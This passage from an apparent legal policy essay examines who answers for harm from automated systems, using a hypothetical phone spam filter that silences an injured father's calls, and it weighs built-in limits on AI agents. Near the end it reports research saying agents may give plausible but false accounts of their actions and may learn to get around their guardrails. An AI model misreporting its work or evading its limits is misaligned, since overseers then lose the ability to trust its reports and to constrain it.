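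The Act will also leave out most of the systems people meet every day. Call filters and shopping agents aren't on the list, and cars mostly follow separate vehicle rules. Even where Article 14 applies, it lets overseers reverse a decision but doesn't give the person affected a right to have it reversed.

### Paying for harm from defective software

The GDPR lets people claim compensation when a company breaks its rules, but a system can cause harm without breaking them. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), helps in some of those cases because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Some summaries say 9 December, which was the date in the original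 text before the EU corrected it.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover other financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent wastes. Fowler couldn't have used this directive to recover the $31.43.

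An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's software. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

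Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It also can't exclude liability in its terms and conditions.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply isn't convincing on liability, because the AI Act provides no compensation.

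### Contracts that software makes

American law on "electronic agents" mainly settles whether a deal is binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Its official commentary treats such a program as a tool and holds its user responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds, so people could still dispute whether they are bound by an agent that didn't follow its instructions.

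The model law lets people cancel some orders made by mistake. A customer who types 100 dozen eggs instead of one dozen can cancel the order if the shop's software gave them no chance to correct the mistake, they report it promptly, and they don't use the eggs. But this rule covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's software, so it may not help when the customer's own agent makes the error.

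A United Nations model law on automated contracting has a broader exception. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user isn't responsible if the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shop might have to question a household's order for 100 dozen eggs, but it would have no reason to question Fowler's.

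### What each law misses

| Law | Everyday mistakes it mostly misses |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its British replacement | Single blocked calls, brief cuts in a car's power, and harm to businesses |
| California's rules | Blocked calls, speed limiters and grocery orders |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Call filters, shopping agents and most functions in cars |
| Product Liability Directive | Unwanted purchases, missed calls and lost wages when nobody is injured |
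| US law on electronic agents | Anything that isn't a transaction |

Industry-specific rules fill some of the gaps, including rules on disputed call blocks, vehicle recalls, card refunds and platform work. Protection is weakest for frequent small mistakes that affect someone other than the customer.

### An update that silences a father's calls

Suppose Ana's father lives in a block of flats for older people, where every outgoing call shows the same number. In March 2027 her phone installs an update overnight that includes a new spam model from another company. The model treats the many short calls from that number as suspicious, so her father's calls now go silently to a list she never opens. One night he falls, calls her three times instead of the emergency services, and lies on the floor until morning. The delay makes his injury worse.

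| Who might answer for the injury | Under EU law | Under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Probably not. Her failure to check the list doesn't reduce what the phone's maker owes her father | Probably not, though the maker may argue that she should have checked |
| Phone maker | Yes, if the update made the phone defective and this worsened the injury | Perhaps, under state law on negligence or defective products |
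| Model supplier | Yes, if its model was defective and made the phone defective, unless the fault came from the maker's design or instructions | Perhaps, if the model itself was defective or the supplier helped build it into the phone |
| Phone company | Not for a filter on the phone, but possibly for its own network filter | Not for a filter on the phone. Federal rules also protect it from some claims over its own |

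None of these companies can expect to escape responsibility by arguing that the software made the decision. Reed and colleagues report that after the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument.

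The hardest part of the father's EU claim is showing that the phone was defective, meaning it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. If Ana had saved the number and the maker had promised that saved contacts would get through, silencing the call would look like an obvious malfunction. If she hadn't saved it, the maker could reply that every spam filter makes some mistakes and that her father could have called the emergency services. A court could also reduce his compensation if it found him partly at fault.

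The date of sale could also defeat the claim. If Ana's phone reached the market in 2025, the old directive still covers it, so her family could have different rights from a family with a newer phone that received the same update. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. But where product safety law sets no specific threshold, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee. A routine filter update may not qualify. Ana's father could argue that the update is itself a product that reached the market in 2027, but the courts haven't yet had a chance to decide this.

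If nobody had been hurt, Ana could not claim compensation for the missed calls under the directive. EU sales law might still help her get the filter fixed, because a shop has to put the problem right when a fairly new phone no longer works as the contract promised.

In the United States the result depends more on the state, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but an early ruling by one trial court doesn't bind other courts. Without an injury, Ana would probably get nothing, because the phone's terms are likely to limit her claims and a lawsuit would cost more than she could win.

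The maker could have prevented the problem much more easily. Before switching to the new model, the phone could have compared the new model's decisions with the old one's and requested Ana's approval before silencing a number she had answered dozens of times.

### Whether limits must be built in

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, argue that companies need this kind of prevention. They think an organisation must set technical limits on what an AI agent can do, not just have policies for reviewing its decisions.

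They give several reasons. An agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, so its user can't foresee every action. Its explanation of what it did may be plausible but false, which makes a later review unreliable. Its mistakes may also not recur in the same form, so the company learns little about the next one from correcting the last. The necessary knowledge is also divided among several parties. In Ana's case, the supplier knows how the model tends to fail, the maker knows how the phone uses it, and only Ana knows whose number it is.

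Reed and colleagues also point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the company doing it, so a company may prefer not to know. The Product Liability Directive only partly solves this, because a court can make a company disclose only the records it has, and a company may never have counted its filter's mistakes. This is a good reason for the law to require companies to keep such records.

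Neither of the two enforcement cases they cite in support of built-in limits shows that the law already requires technical limits on agents. They present the cases, against the clothing company H&M in Germany and Snap in Britain, as examples of autonomous decisions by AI that profiled employees. But the H&M case was mainly about managers who recorded details of employees' illnesses and beliefs. The Snap case was about the risk assessment for a chatbot, and the regulator closed it in 2024 without a fine.

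The argument from timing is stronger. When harm is done before anyone can respond, only a limit set in advance can prevent it. A later review can't help Ana's father during the night he spends on the floor or make a stranger forget the keyboard seller's address.

The main objection to limits is that they also stop actions people want. Suppose a shopping agent places 1,000 orders, ten of them unwanted. A limit would stop eight of the unwanted orders but also 50 wanted ones, and each wanted order it stops costs the customer $1 in trouble. If the shop refunds mistakes, so that an unwanted order costs the customer only $5 in time and fees, the limit saves $40 and costs $50, so reviewing orders afterwards is better. If the agent makes bank transfers instead, and nobody can recover the $500 lost in each mistake, the same limit saves $4,000.

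Reed and colleagues accept a similar trade-off in a footnote. They would generally require an AI system to perform at least as well as a human, but concede that society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the system greatly shortens the wait. The same could be true of prescription renewals in Utah, where a strict limit might leave some patients without their medicine.

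So their argument seems right for actions that are severe or hard to reverse, but too strong for other actions. Limits also work best when software outside the agent enforces them, as with AP2's payment mandates. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that training may encourage agents to find ways around their guardrails.

People blocked by built-in limits need redress too. A spam filter limits who can reach a phone, and one kept Ana's father from reaching her. Whoever builds a limit should record what it stops and give the people it stops a quick way to object.
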